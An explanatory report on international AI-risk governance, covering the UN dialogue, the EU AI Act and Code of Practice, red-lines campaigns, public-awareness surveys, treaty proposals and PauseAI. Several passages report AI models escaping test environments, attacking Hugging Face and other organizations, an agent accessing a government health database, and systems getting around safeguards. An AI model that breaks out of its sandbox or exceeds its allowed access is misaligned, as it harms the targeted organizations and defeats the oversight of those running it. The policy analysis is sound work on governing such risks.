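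Much of this apparent disagreement with the core could come from governments' different circumstances. By the panel's figures, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%. A government with almost no such computing power has little say over how companies build frontier AI and a lot to gain from access. It could fear a loss of control as much as researchers in Berkeley do and still ask for computers and training first. Capacity also includes the ability to regulate, so the two aims partly overlap.

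The meeting produced a co-chairs' summary but no binding rules. The General Assembly has given the panel a three-year mandate but has authorized only one more session of the dialogue, in New York in May 2027. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) argues that the process cannot counter American and Chinese dominance, but that it could help other countries develop shared safety standards and strengthen their collective position.

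### Are declarations cheap?

One objection is that governments can promise future generations almost anything, because those generations will never be able to vote them out. The lack of an envoy is good evidence for this objection, since governments would not fund even a small office to follow up on their promise.

The United Nations University points to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, which was also short and had no legal force of its own, yet most countries have since written parts of it into national law. However, governments followed it with two binding covenants in 1966, and several regions set up human rights courts. UNESCO's declaration of 1997 had no such follow-up. There is some reason for hope if governments use the 2028 review to agree on something firmer, but little if they only restate the text.

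The negotiators' behavior suggests that the Declaration's wording matters. The Stimson Center's *Who Could Be the Special Envoy for Future Generations?* (2024) reports that every sentence was in dispute for months. Diplomats removed the "rights" of future generations, which they had little reason to do if they thought the word harmless. Courts have begun to rule in favor of protecting future generations, according to Eco-Business' *The United Nations wants to appoint a special envoy for future generations*, and a lawyer could have cited those rights in such a case. However, the argument is weaker for the text that survived, because governments kept only what they felt safe signing.

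Supporters also point to developments within countries. SOIF's *Why an UN Envoy for Future Generations Cannot Wait* mentions a futures caucus in Kenya's Senate and public debates in Norway about how to use the nation's wealth. It is hard to know whether these would have happened without the Declaration. Wales, Hungary and Finland had created official advocates or committees for future generations long before 2024, so these did not result from the Declaration, although other governments can copy them.

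### Present needs

Many developing countries have worried that a focus on future generations would take money and attention from people who are poor now. The drafts reflect this concern but don't identify which governments raised it. Between March and September, negotiators added references to the right to development, the special challenges of African countries and small islands, and the principle that countries' duties on climate change depend on their circumstances and means.

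The most telling change is in the commitment on poverty. The March draft promised to meet present needs "without compromising the ability of future generations to meet their needs", a standard phrase in UN documents since 1987. In the final text, ending poverty instead helps to build "a more prosperous foundation" for later generations. The revision removes the suggestion that the interests of present and future people might conflict and presents them as aligned.

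The negotiations did not simply divide rich countries from poor ones. Jamaica helped lead them, and small island states have more reason than most to care about the next century. In its *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the South Centre, a Geneva-based organization of developing countries, asked for commitments with financing and measurable progress rather than rejecting global rules on AI.

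A common reply is that the same measures often help both groups. Disease surveillance and food reserves, for example, would save lives in the next pandemic or drought as well as in a global catastrophe. But resealing the waste store would do nothing for anyone alive, and the money could save 200,000 people now, so it matters who pays. Governments agreed in the Declaration that the poorest should not bear disproportionate costs of reducing risks, so the country that produced the waste should pay, but governments created no fund or rule to ensure this.

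Advocates may not need to mention future generations when a danger could strike within decades. A 1% chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone amounts to about 80 million expected deaths among people already living, most of them in developing countries. A government that prioritizes reducing poverty could accept that argument without deciding what it owes to people born centuries from now.

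## Precaution and the European Union's rules on AI

Unlike the UN, the European Union can pass laws that bind companies directly and fine those that break them. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine the makers of the most capable AI models. European officials handle uncertain dangers using the precautionary principle, which differs from the reasoning common at the core of existential-risk research.

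### Acting before the evidence is in

The precautionary principle is the idea that governments may act against a serious danger before scientists know how large it is. West German officials made it part of environmental policy in the 1970s. The EU's founding treaty required it only for protecting the environment and did not define it. The European Commission therefore set out guidelines in its *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), which also apply the principle to human, animal and plant health.

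Officials can use the precautionary principle when they have identified a possible harm and scientists cannot determine the risk with enough certainty. *The precautionary principle* (2019) explains that officials must also have reasonable grounds to consider the risk plausible. Politicians then decide how much risk society should accept. They can ban a product, pay for research or do nothing. Their response should be proportionate, treat similar cases alike and take account of the drawbacks of acting and of not acting. They should review it as the science improves. They may also make a company prove that its product is safe.

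The European Commission's version of the precautionary principle explicitly rejects the search for zero risk. It is milder than the popular version, in which governments ban anything that nobody has proved safe. But officials can still act without knowing the probability of harm. In a trade dispute over growth hormones, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body ruled that a risk assessment need not be quantitative or establish a minimum degree of risk.

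Researchers at the core more often reason by expected value, multiplying the chance of each outcome by how good or bad it would be and adding up the results. Some proposals are closer to precaution, such as Bostrom's 2002 proposal to maximize the chance of avoiding an existential disaster.

Suppose a company has engineered a harmless, contagious virus that makes people immune to a deadly disease. Releasing it would save 20,000 lives, but it might mutate into a strain that kills everyone. Three specialists give very different estimates of the chance of this mutation. The table shows the expected deaths under each estimate, first for the 8 billion people alive today and then for ten trillion people who might live in the future.

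| Chance that the virus kills everyone | Expected deaths, people alive today | Expected loss, future people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | 1 billion |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | 10 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 8 | 10,000 |
| Average of the three (about 1 in 30,000) | 270,000 | 340 million |

Someone who counts only people alive today would release the virus if she accepted the second or third estimate. If she gave the three specialists equal weight, she would refuse, almost entirely because of the most worried specialist's estimate. A longtermist would release it only if she accepted the third estimate. The decision therefore depends on which specialists to believe and which people to count, and neither can be determined by calculation.

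Officials using the precautionary principle would not have to choose among the estimates. Viruses are known to mutate, so the danger is plausible, and specialists who disagree by a factor of 100,000 have not settled its size. The officials would probably forbid the release for now and ask the company for evidence from contained trials. But people would die of the disease in the meantime, and the Commission's guidelines do not explain how to weigh those deaths against a danger of unknown size. The temporary ban might also never end, because no trial of a few thousand animals could rule out a one-in-a-million mutation.

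The precautionary principle is less strict about dangers that nobody can explain. If a critic said that the virus might destroy the world but could not describe how, officials could ignore the warning. A longtermist could ignore it only by arguing that the chance was below 1 in 500 million, because with ten trillion future lives at stake, any higher chance would outweigh the 20,000 lives saved. How the principle applies to AI therefore depends heavily on whether officials find a loss of human control plausible.

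### How general-purpose models entered the AI Act

The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI by use. It banned a few uses, regulated "high-risk" ones such as hiring, and left most others alone. General-purpose models fit this scheme badly because the same model can write a poem, screen job applicants or look for security flaws.

National governments included general-purpose AI in the position they adopted on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Parliament adopted its own position on 14 June 2023, according to European Sources Online, and proposed specific duties for the makers of foundation models. That November, France, Germany and Italy instead proposed codes of conduct, at first without penalties. Two startups, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, hoped to compete with the American companies.

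The negotiators reached a deal in December, after Spanish mediation in which ORCG says it played a part. It requires every maker of a general-purpose model to disclose information about the model, and the makers of the most capable models also to manage "systemic risk". The three governments got the code they wanted, but it is backed by law.

The European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), defines a systemic risk by three conditions. The risk must be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale through the products built on a model.

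This legal category overlaps only partly with global catastrophic risk. It has no minimum death toll, so a frontier model that manipulated voters across Europe could qualify without killing anyone. If terrorists used a small, old biology model to design a pandemic virus, millions could die, but the risk would fall outside the category because it would not be specific to the most advanced models. The scientific sense of systemic risk, in which failures spread through connected systems, appears only in the condition about spreading at scale.

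The law presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Ten thousand chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would pass this threshold in about a month. A company can contest the presumption, and the Commission can change the threshold or classify a model trained with less computation as risky.

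Computing power is easy to measure in advance, but it is a crude guide to danger. The number of models above a fixed threshold also grows as chips get cheaper. The experts who drafted the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's code assumed the rules would cover only 5 to 15 companies. In a statement published with the chapter, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years, and urged the European Commission to update the threshold.

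### The Code of Practice

The makers of models with systemic risk must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out a detailed way to meet these requirements. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must still comply with the law. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

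According to CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and the Code lists power-seeking as one possible cause. The EU has therefore endorsed a list that includes the problem 80,000 Hours ranks first.

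For each risk, a company estimates how likely and severe the harm is, decides whether the risk is acceptable, and adds safeguards until it is. It must also forecast when its models will reach the next level of risk. Before selling a model, it sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules. It has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP.

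The Code combines the two ways of reasoning about risk. The Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, much as expected-value reasoning does. But the Code's safety chapter invokes the precautionary principle for risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess, and directs companies to look for such risks by extrapolating from current trends.

In one respect, however, the Code is less precautionary than the Commission's guidelines of 2000, which made the acceptable level of risk a political decision. Under the Code, each company writes its own criteria and justifies them to the AI Office. It also needs no prior approval to sell a model, unlike a drug company selling a medicine. The AI Office can object to weak criteria, but it needs enough specialists to recognize them. The Code's drafters wanted the Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and complained that nobody there was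 assigned to follow the latest developments in AI.

### The first test of enforcement

The duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model, order safeguards, and restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

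The rules soon faced their first test. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic said that its model Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organizations. In October the Commission sent both companies requests for information. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described this as an investigation.

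As of 6 December 2026, the Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic and had not announced formal proceedings. These could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), which relies on a Bloomberg report with unnamed sources. The Commission also wanted to know whether the models had attacked any organizations based in the EU.

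The case may depend on the Act's exemption for research and testing done before a company puts a model on the market, because both sets of break-ins happened during tests. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers therefore dispute how far the Act reaches. The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested that the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The exemption would also be a weaker defense for any model that was already on sale. The Code supports the Commission's case because signatories agree to manage risks throughout a model's life, including development, but a voluntary code cannot extend the law.

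If the exemption covers the break-ins, the EU's rules on loss of control will not apply inside companies' own laboratories, where they are most likely to lose control first.

### Who pressed for these rules

Several small nonprofits pushed for rules of this kind. Public records show what they asked for and which positions they held, but rarely what would have happened without them.

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit with staff in Brussels, has the longest record. In its 2021 submission to the Commission, it argued that the Act should cover general-purpose systems. The French presidency of the Council proposed duties for such systems in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT's release, so the public alarm that followed did not prompt the idea. The institute may have had some influence, but other organizations made the same request. Because the institute is American, its success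 would not show that Europeans had reached the core's conclusions by themselves.

The Future Society, founded in 2014, has staff in several countries. In September 2023 it proposed dividing general-purpose models into tiers, with the strictest duties for the most capable. The EU's AI Act adopted a similar structure, though officials and other advisers were discussing tiers at the same time.

The KIRA Center, a Berlin group, had the strongest formal position. The Commission appointed its director, Daniel Privitera, as a vice-chair of the working group on technical measures against systemic risk, and Yoshua Bengio as the group's chair. Researchers from Oxford and Cambridge also helped shape the text, as chairs or vice-chairs in the three groups responsible for the safety chapter.

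Belonging to a working group means much less, since about 1,000 people and organizations, including ORCG, took part in drafting the Code. SaferAI and the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), both in Paris, also contributed to the debate. SaferAI grades companies on how they manage risk and says it has helped write technical standards for the Act. Pour Demain, a Swiss think tank, also worked on the rules, which affect Swiss companies selling in the EU. One of its staff wrote a public guide to the Code with someone from the Future of Life Institute.

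The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has asked for regulation and also proposed a large public laboratory for trustworthy AI, modeled on CERN, the European center for particle physics. The laboratory would give governments frontier research of their own, so they would depend less on what American companies disclose.

In 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, added up the spending that technology companies had declared in the EU's Transparency Register. They found that the industry spent about €151 million a year on lobbying the EU, including €10 million by Meta. The nonprofits had far smaller teams, so their influence probably came less from money than from having technical proposals ready when negotiators needed them.

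### The call for red lines

CeSIA and The Future Society also tried to extend such rules beyond Europe. With the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, they organized the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which the journalist Maria Ressa announced at the UN on 22 September 2025. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do or be used for, with strong means of enforcement.

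More than 200 prominent people and 70 organizations had signed the call by its launch, including ten Nobel laureates and nine former heads of state or ministers, according to Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). The campaign's website later listed more than 300 people and 90 organizations. The signatories are unusually varied for a statement on AI and include OpenAI's chief scientist, the Chinese AI company Z.ai, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Centre for Future Generations.

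The call drew broad support partly because it did not endorse any particular red line. The organizers gave examples, such as forbidding AI to decide on the use of nuclear weapons, copy itself without permission, or run in a form that people cannot shut down, but they left the choice of red lines to scientists and diplomats.

One commenter on LessWrong, a forum popular with the core's AI researchers, was disappointed that *Global Call for AI Red Lines Signed by Nobel Laureates* did not mention extinction. Another thought extinction might be too vague a danger for such a text. The call does warn that AI could soon far surpass human abilities and become hard to control. Segerie, CeSIA's director, agreed that the next step was to press for concrete red lines.

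The organizers then held six workshops in five countries within six months. They reported that the same six subjects came up each time: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and the safety of children. These include all four risks that the EU's Code requires companies to assess. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the same people worked on both efforts. Bengio, for example, signed the call and helped draft the Code.

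The organizers had hoped that governments would endorse a first set of red lines at a summit in India in February 2026, but they later mentioned only a workshop there. Political support grew much faster in September, when the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, asked for common limits and independent verification, as Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026) reported. Two weeks later, a group of national leaders issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland published. They wanted mandatory safety tests, shared incident reports and possibly a new UN-backed institution, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

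The earlier campaign helped, but the break-ins probably did more to persuade the leaders. Their statement cites AI systems that had recently got around safeguards in tests. On 23 September, the day the UN Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. At the Security Council meeting, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that international talks "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

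The next day, CeSIA, The Future Society and the group AI Safety Connect made a narrower demand in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026). They asked governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves more capable, until it can be done safely. The Future of Life Institute and the Dutch campaign group Existential Risk Observatory also signed. According to the statement, more than 27 heads of state and government support the leaders' call. The signatories asked those leaders to open negotiations on international limits.

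By early December 2026, governments had not reached the agreement the campaign wanted by the end of the year. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, Secretary-General Guterres had in effect set a later date by urging countries to develop a common framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The campaign helped make red lines a normal subject for diplomats, but it did not produce a treaty, or even formal talks on one that included the United States.

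### Objections and replies

Critics often object that the EU is regulating an industry based mostly elsewhere. Nearly all frontier developers are American or Chinese, and Mistral is the main European exception. If the foreign developers ignored the EU, its rules would protect nobody.

The EU's AI Act can influence companies outside Europe because it applies to any company that sells a model in the EU, wherever it is based, and companies want access to this rich market of about 450 million people. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this influence the Brussels effect. It should be fairly strong for safety tests, since a company usually trains one model for the whole world and has little reason to test it only for Europeans. It would be weaker for safeguards that a company can switch on for European users alone. Companies can also keep products out of Europe, as Meta did with some of its models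 in 2024.

European business leaders object that the rules slow down European companies. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 firms, including Mistral and Airbus, asked the Commission to delay parts of the Act by two years. The systemic-risk duties are a small part of this burden, because most European companies use other firms' models or train much smaller ones. The Commission's safety chapter also allows simpler procedures for small and medium-sized companies. But the objection will grow stronger if the Commission keeps the current computing threshold, because duties designed for about a dozen companies would then apply to many that are far from the frontier.

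Critics have also accused industry and foreign donors of steering the expert groups. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that model developers had their own workshops with the Code's chairs, while most other participants had far less chance to speak. Other critics worry about the American philanthropists who fund many AI-risk nonprofits. The chairs reply that they took comments from companies, civil society and independent experts through several rounds of drafting. They also criticized the Commission in public and asked for better whistleblower protection, which people working for the industry would be unlikely to do.

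The Code's list of risks is better evidence than anyone's account of the process. In March 2025, members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that a draft made it optional to assess several risks to fundamental rights and democracy. The final version requires companies to consider such risks, but it makes assessment mandatory in every case for only four specified risks. Three of the four (weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control) have long been priorities of the core. This does not prove that donors bought the result, since governments fear weapons and cyberattacks for their own reasons. But the EU's most detailed rules on AI are closer to the core's priorities than to those of many European rights groups.

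The Brussels effect is also weak for models that companies use only internally. If a company used its most capable model only for its own research in California and never sold it in Europe, the prospect of losing European customers would give the Commission little influence over that model. This is why the groups behind the September statement want an authority that can make developers prove their systems safe even when they only use them internally. The EU cannot by itself create an authority with power over developers in California or Beijing.

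## Public awareness as a way to reduce risk

An authority over developers in California and Beijing would need the consent of the American and Chinese governments. The Existential Risk Observatory, a foundation set up in Amsterdam in May 2021, doubts that governments will take such steps while most voters know nothing about the danger. Unlike ORCG and the Simon Institute, which try to persuade officials, the Observatory tries to inform the general public, which it considers the first step in reducing the risk.

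The Observatory uses "awareness" to mean connecting a danger such as AI with human extinction. Awareness does not guarantee concern or action. Someone can know why some scientists fear AI and think those scientists are wrong, or share their fear and still vote based on housing prices.

### From a newspaper article to lower risk

The Observatory's founders argued that researchers understandably put research first, so hardly anyone explains existential risk to a general audience. They expected wider awareness to bring in talent and money, lead to new institutes and make governments prioritize the subject. It would also draw in more kinds of people, which should make humanity's response more robust. All of this would lower the chance of extinction.

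Recruiting researchers and gaining political priority require different audiences. A single article might recruit a computer science student, who could do useful research even if nobody else read the article. Political pressure requires a great many voters who care enough for a politician to notice. If the aim is to recruit researchers, a lecture at a technical university may be a better use of effort than an article in a national newspaper.

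The early steps in this argument have much more evidence behind them than the later ones. Experiments show that articles and videos can make people think of AI as an extinction risk and make some of them favor a pause. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper co-written by the Centre for Future Generations, cites films that brought an issue to public attention, such as *The Day After* on nuclear war and *An Inconvenient Truth* on climate change. But the Observatory does not seem to have measured how many researchers, donors or institutes its coverage produced. Public pressure also lowers the risk only if governments respond with policies that work.

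One of the Observatory's examples fits the argument poorly. In a fundraising appeal in November 2024, its director, Otto Barten, called low awareness a major reason why regulation such as California's SB 1047, a safety bill for the largest AI models, does not pass. Yet California's legislature passed the bill even though the Observatory put awareness in the United States at only about 15% at the time. Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed it after heavy lobbying by technology companies. Greater awareness might have made the veto politically riskier for him.

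### The Observatory's record

The founders aimed to raise the number of articles about existential risk in major Dutch news outlets by 25% by the end of March 2022. By the Observatory's count, the national press published seven such articles on AI in 2021 without its help. The Observatory placed two more, in *De Telegraaf* and *Het Parool*, an increase of 29%.

The two newspapers claimed about 1.2 million readers between them. Suppose one in 20 of them read the article, 40% of those came to see AI as an extinction risk, and half of that group still did some months later. The articles would then have had a lasting effect on 12,000 people, or less than 0.1% of Dutch adults. That is a good result for a small, self-funded group, but it would not change an election.

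The Observatory also organized a conference on existential risk and then began publishing in the American media. By November 2024 it had published four pieces in *TIME* and about 20 other items in two years, and had held four debates at which researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell met journalists and members of parliament. Barten estimated that $35,000 would pay for two articles in leading outlets and ten supporting ones, and $20,000 for one event.

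The clearest political result in the Netherlands came in 2023. Parliament unanimously accepted a motion by Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz, a member for the liberal party D66, asking for more scientific research on AI safety, according to Pakhuis de Zwijger, an Amsterdam debating center. She later spoke there at an event with the Observatory, which had called for such research in Dutch newspapers. The Observatory may therefore have helped, but ChatGPT had already put AI on parliamentary agendas. Dutch motions are also easier to pass unanimously because they do not bind the government or set aside any money.

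At first the Observatory dealt with all existential risks and tried out social media campaigns about climate change, pandemics and AI. By late 2024 it described its work as reducing the existential risk from AI. This brought it closer to the priorities of the core, whose funders were by then among its supporters.

### What the experiments found

For its first experiment, in December 2022, the Observatory recruited 500 adults in the United States and the Netherlands through Prolific, a website that finds participants for surveys, and divided them into ten groups of 50. Participants listed the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years, and estimated the chance that AI would do so. They then read an article or watched a video and answered again. The researchers counted a participant's awareness as increased if they added AI to their list or moved it up.

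By this measure, awareness increased in 40% of participants on average, and in 26% to 64% depending on the item. The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. The items included videos of Elon Musk and the YouTuber PewDiePie, CNN and CNBC coverage of Stephen Hawking's warnings, and articles from *Salon*, *Vox* and *The Washington Post*.

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans, again with 50 people per item, and added a question asking people to rate their concern from 0 to 10. The table shows the results, some of which are approximate.

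| Item | Participants whose awareness increased | Rise in estimated chance of extinction by AI | Rise in concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Economist*, on stopping AI from going rogue | 52% | 8 points | 1.5 |
| CNN, interview with Stuart Russell | 48% | 9 points | 1.5 |
| CNBC, interview with Gary Marcus | 48% | 9 points | 1.3 |
| *TIME*, Eliezer Yudkowsky | 48% | 11 points | 1.3 |
| *TIME*, Barten and Roman Yampolskiy | 30–48% | 4 points | 1.3 |
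| Fox News, article | 30% | 4 points | 0.9 |
| Fox News, video | 30% | 8 points | 0.7 |

The article by Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised people's estimates the most. It called for shutting down advanced AI development altogether. Barten's own article was among those that raised them least. The Observatory suggests that Fox News did worse because only 58% of participants trusted it, compared with more than 80% for the other outlets. But with only 50 people per item, each awareness figure could be off by about 14 points in either direction, so most of the ranking could be due to chance.

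The overall increase is too large to be chance, but the design probably exaggerates it. The study had no control group, and people who have just watched a video about AI can guess why someone is asking them the same question again. The Observatory also did not follow up with its participants, so Barten relies on earlier research by others when he says that about half of the effect lasts.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Unveiling the American public opinion on AI moratorium* reports the same participants' views on a six-month pause in training models more capable than GPT-4. The share who wanted companies to pause rose from 24% to 39%. If companies did not pause, 35% wanted the government to impose a pause, up from 22%. A commenter warned that people on Prolific are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. The Observatory replied that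 its sample was large enough for effects of this size. A large sample reduces the risk of a chance result, but it does not correct for unrepresentative participants.

Another survey found much smaller effects. Grace (2024), in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, tested written arguments for AI risk that she and Nathan Young had compiled. According to PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, about 570 people took part, and their estimates of the risk rose by an average of 1.3% when they saw no counterarguments. When they saw counterarguments, more people lowered their estimates than raised them. A professor on television may be more persuasive than an argument on a wiki, but people hear both sides in a real public debate, so the Observatory's figures are probably close to an upper limit.

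### How many people are aware?

The answers people gave before seeing any article also provide a rough record of awareness in the United States. Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* gives the share who named AI among their three likeliest causes of extinction:

| Survey | Share naming AI |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
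| December 2025 | 24% |
| Summer 2026 | 34% |

Each survey had about 300 people, which gives the later figures a margin of error of four or five points, so the rise from 12% to 15% could be chance, but the rise since then could not. The Observatory links the first increase to ChatGPT, and the latest to faster progress in AI and the summer's news about rogue AI agents. If Prolific's users were typical of American adults, the increase since April 2024 would amount to about 50 million people. A few dozen articles and debates cannot explain a change of that size, so events have probably raised awareness far more than advocacy has.

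The question is open-ended, so it does not suggest AI to respondents. But it misclassifies some people. It counts someone as unaware if they have read widely about AI and still think that nuclear war, a pandemic and an asteroid are more likely, and it counts someone who writes "robots" as a joke as aware. The Observatory says that the 34% is not very meaningful on its own, and puts more weight on the trend.

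Pollsters who mention AI in the question get higher figures. In 2025 about four in ten Americans told YouGov that they were at least somewhat concerned that AI could end the human race. A Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries that year found that about half of adults in the United States, Italy and Greece were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with about a third in the typical country. Pew did not ask about extinction, and many people worry about AI because they fear for their jobs. No European country seems to have a series like the Observatory's, so it is hard to tell whether awareness has risen as quickly in Europe.

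The Existential Risk Observatory concluded in *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* that majority support for regulation aimed specifically at extinction was still unlikely. One reader replied that if a quarter of the public already named AI unprompted, the work of raising awareness was almost done. This seems right about awareness in the narrow sense, but the public still needs something to demand.

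### A treaty with a trigger

The Observatory advocates the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Barten proposed in TIME in November 2024. Countries would agree now to stop potentially unsafe training once AI came too close to escaping human control. Companies could continue training until then, and the treaty would never affect systems built for a single task, such as finding new medicines. Barten thought many politicians would find this easier to accept than an immediate pause.

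*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) details the treaty, which would cover any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. Public AI safety institutes would choose the threshold. Other proposed thresholds range from 10^21 operations to 10^25, the figure in the EU's AI Act. The institutes would test each model during development, with access to its inner workings, and accredited private auditors would check the security and management of the company building it. If an institute found an unacceptable risk of misuse, malfunction or loss of control, the government concerned would have to make the company pause.

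The treaty would need both the United States and China. Chip makers would report their sales, and cloud companies would report who was using large amounts of computing power. Inspectors could use satellite images and electricity records to look for hidden data centers, then visit any they found. Chips that reveal their location or workload would also help, but they need more research.

The trigger is the hardest part to define. Barten suggested allowing a general-purpose model if its developer could show that the risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002% a year. He described this as the threshold for nuclear reactors, but a reactor accident does not threaten all of humanity. Nobody knows how to measure the risk of losing control of an AI model, and Scholefield and colleagues report that Britain's own institute says its tests cannot certify a system as safe. A limit for each model would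 also let the total risk build up. If companies ran 100 models at this limit for 50 years, and the risks were independent, the chance of losing control at least once would be about 10%.

The proposal is also unclear about who bears the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues write that the institutes should be convinced that a model's risk is acceptable, but also that governments should order a pause if the institutes determine that it is unacceptable. With today's tests, an institute will often be unable to conclude either. In that case, someone who follows the precautionary principle would pause the model, while a company would want to continue.

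Skeptics doubt that the great powers would sign, and favor voluntary standards for now. The White House's rejection of global governance in September 2026 supports their view. Barten replies that once the most powerful countries had signed, each would want to verify that the others complied. A conditional treaty is also easy to join, because nothing has to stop immediately. But the pause would begin just when the most advanced models were most valuable, and a government that signed because joining was easy might then withdraw.

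Scholefield and colleagues accept that an agreement may require the public and policymakers to see the risk differently, and that people may respond only to actual harm. They therefore want companies to report incidents, so that smaller failures can serve as a warning.

### PauseAI

PauseAI wants AI development to stop now. Joep Meindertsma, the former chief executive of a Dutch IT company, helped found it in 2023 and became a full-time activist. Its proposed treaty would create an international AI safety agency to oversee models trained with more than 10^25 operations or expected to exceed the abilities of GPT-4. The treaty would start with the United States and China, followed by the EU. Companies have long since passed the level of GPT-4, which was released in March 2023, and PauseAI's British branch now asks them not to develop the next generation of AI.

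The movement's main method is public protest. Two people attended the first British protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023, according to *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026). In September 2026, tens of thousands of people signed up within days, after news of AI agents hacking companies and warnings of a 10% chance of human extinction by the end of the decade.

Far fewer people have marched than signed up. Around 1,000 joined a PauseAI rally in London on 21 November, according to *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026). Anadolu Ajansı's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* (2026) reported hundreds walking from the BBC to Downing Street. Even the higher figure is no more than about 5% of those who signed up in September. In Germany, a PauseAI rally in Berlin that September was one of the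 first of its kind, according to Walsroder Zeitung's *PauseAI* (2026). Benjamin Schmidt, one of the German activists, gave up a doctorate in bioinformatics for the cause. Working with AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the structure of proteins, changed his mind.

*From catastrophic to concrete*, the Centre for Future Generations' summary of its paper, offers an explanation for the low turnout. People avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't relate a story about extinction to their own lives. Their concern rises more when they hear about nearer harms, such as losing their jobs. A campaign about jobs would probably draw larger crowds, but those crowds might be satisfied with retraining programs and not want a pause.

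PauseAI has not won a pause anywhere. On the day of its protest at Downing Street in September, Louise Haigh, the prime minister's deputy, said the government needed to heed the warnings and was ready to work with international partners. She was responding to the same news that had brought in PauseAI's new supporters, so the protest may have made little difference. However, the demand has spread to other groups. In October, American activists held a nationwide protest for a freeze on rapid AI development, as KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reported.

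### Does alarm backfire?

Warnings that a technology could overpower humanity also suggest that controlling it would be very useful. Musk, whose warnings featured in the Observatory's first experiment, helped to found OpenAI in 2015 partly because he feared what Google might do with advanced AI. In 2023 he started another AI company, xAI. This is good evidence that alarm can feed a race among people with the money to enter it. It is weaker evidence against informing the public, because the companies and governments in the race already know what is at stake. The Observatory found no increase in support for military involvement in AI among people who had seen its media items. But it did not mention China when it asked about a pause, and frightened voters might well prefer that their own country build the technology first.

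Alarm could also divide people along party lines, though so far the opposite seems to have happened in the United States. 600 WREC's *Bipartisan Support For Tighter AI Regulation* (2026) reports that a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters found growing support for stronger regulation in both parties, although Republicans had earlier been more skeptical. But the poll came before the autumn's protests. In September, Eastman (2026) dismissed the protests on a conservative blog, in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*. In December, the environmental group Extinction Rebellion led a march in London that combined AI controls with opposition to data centers. If a pause comes to look like a left-wing cause, Republican support could disappear quickly.

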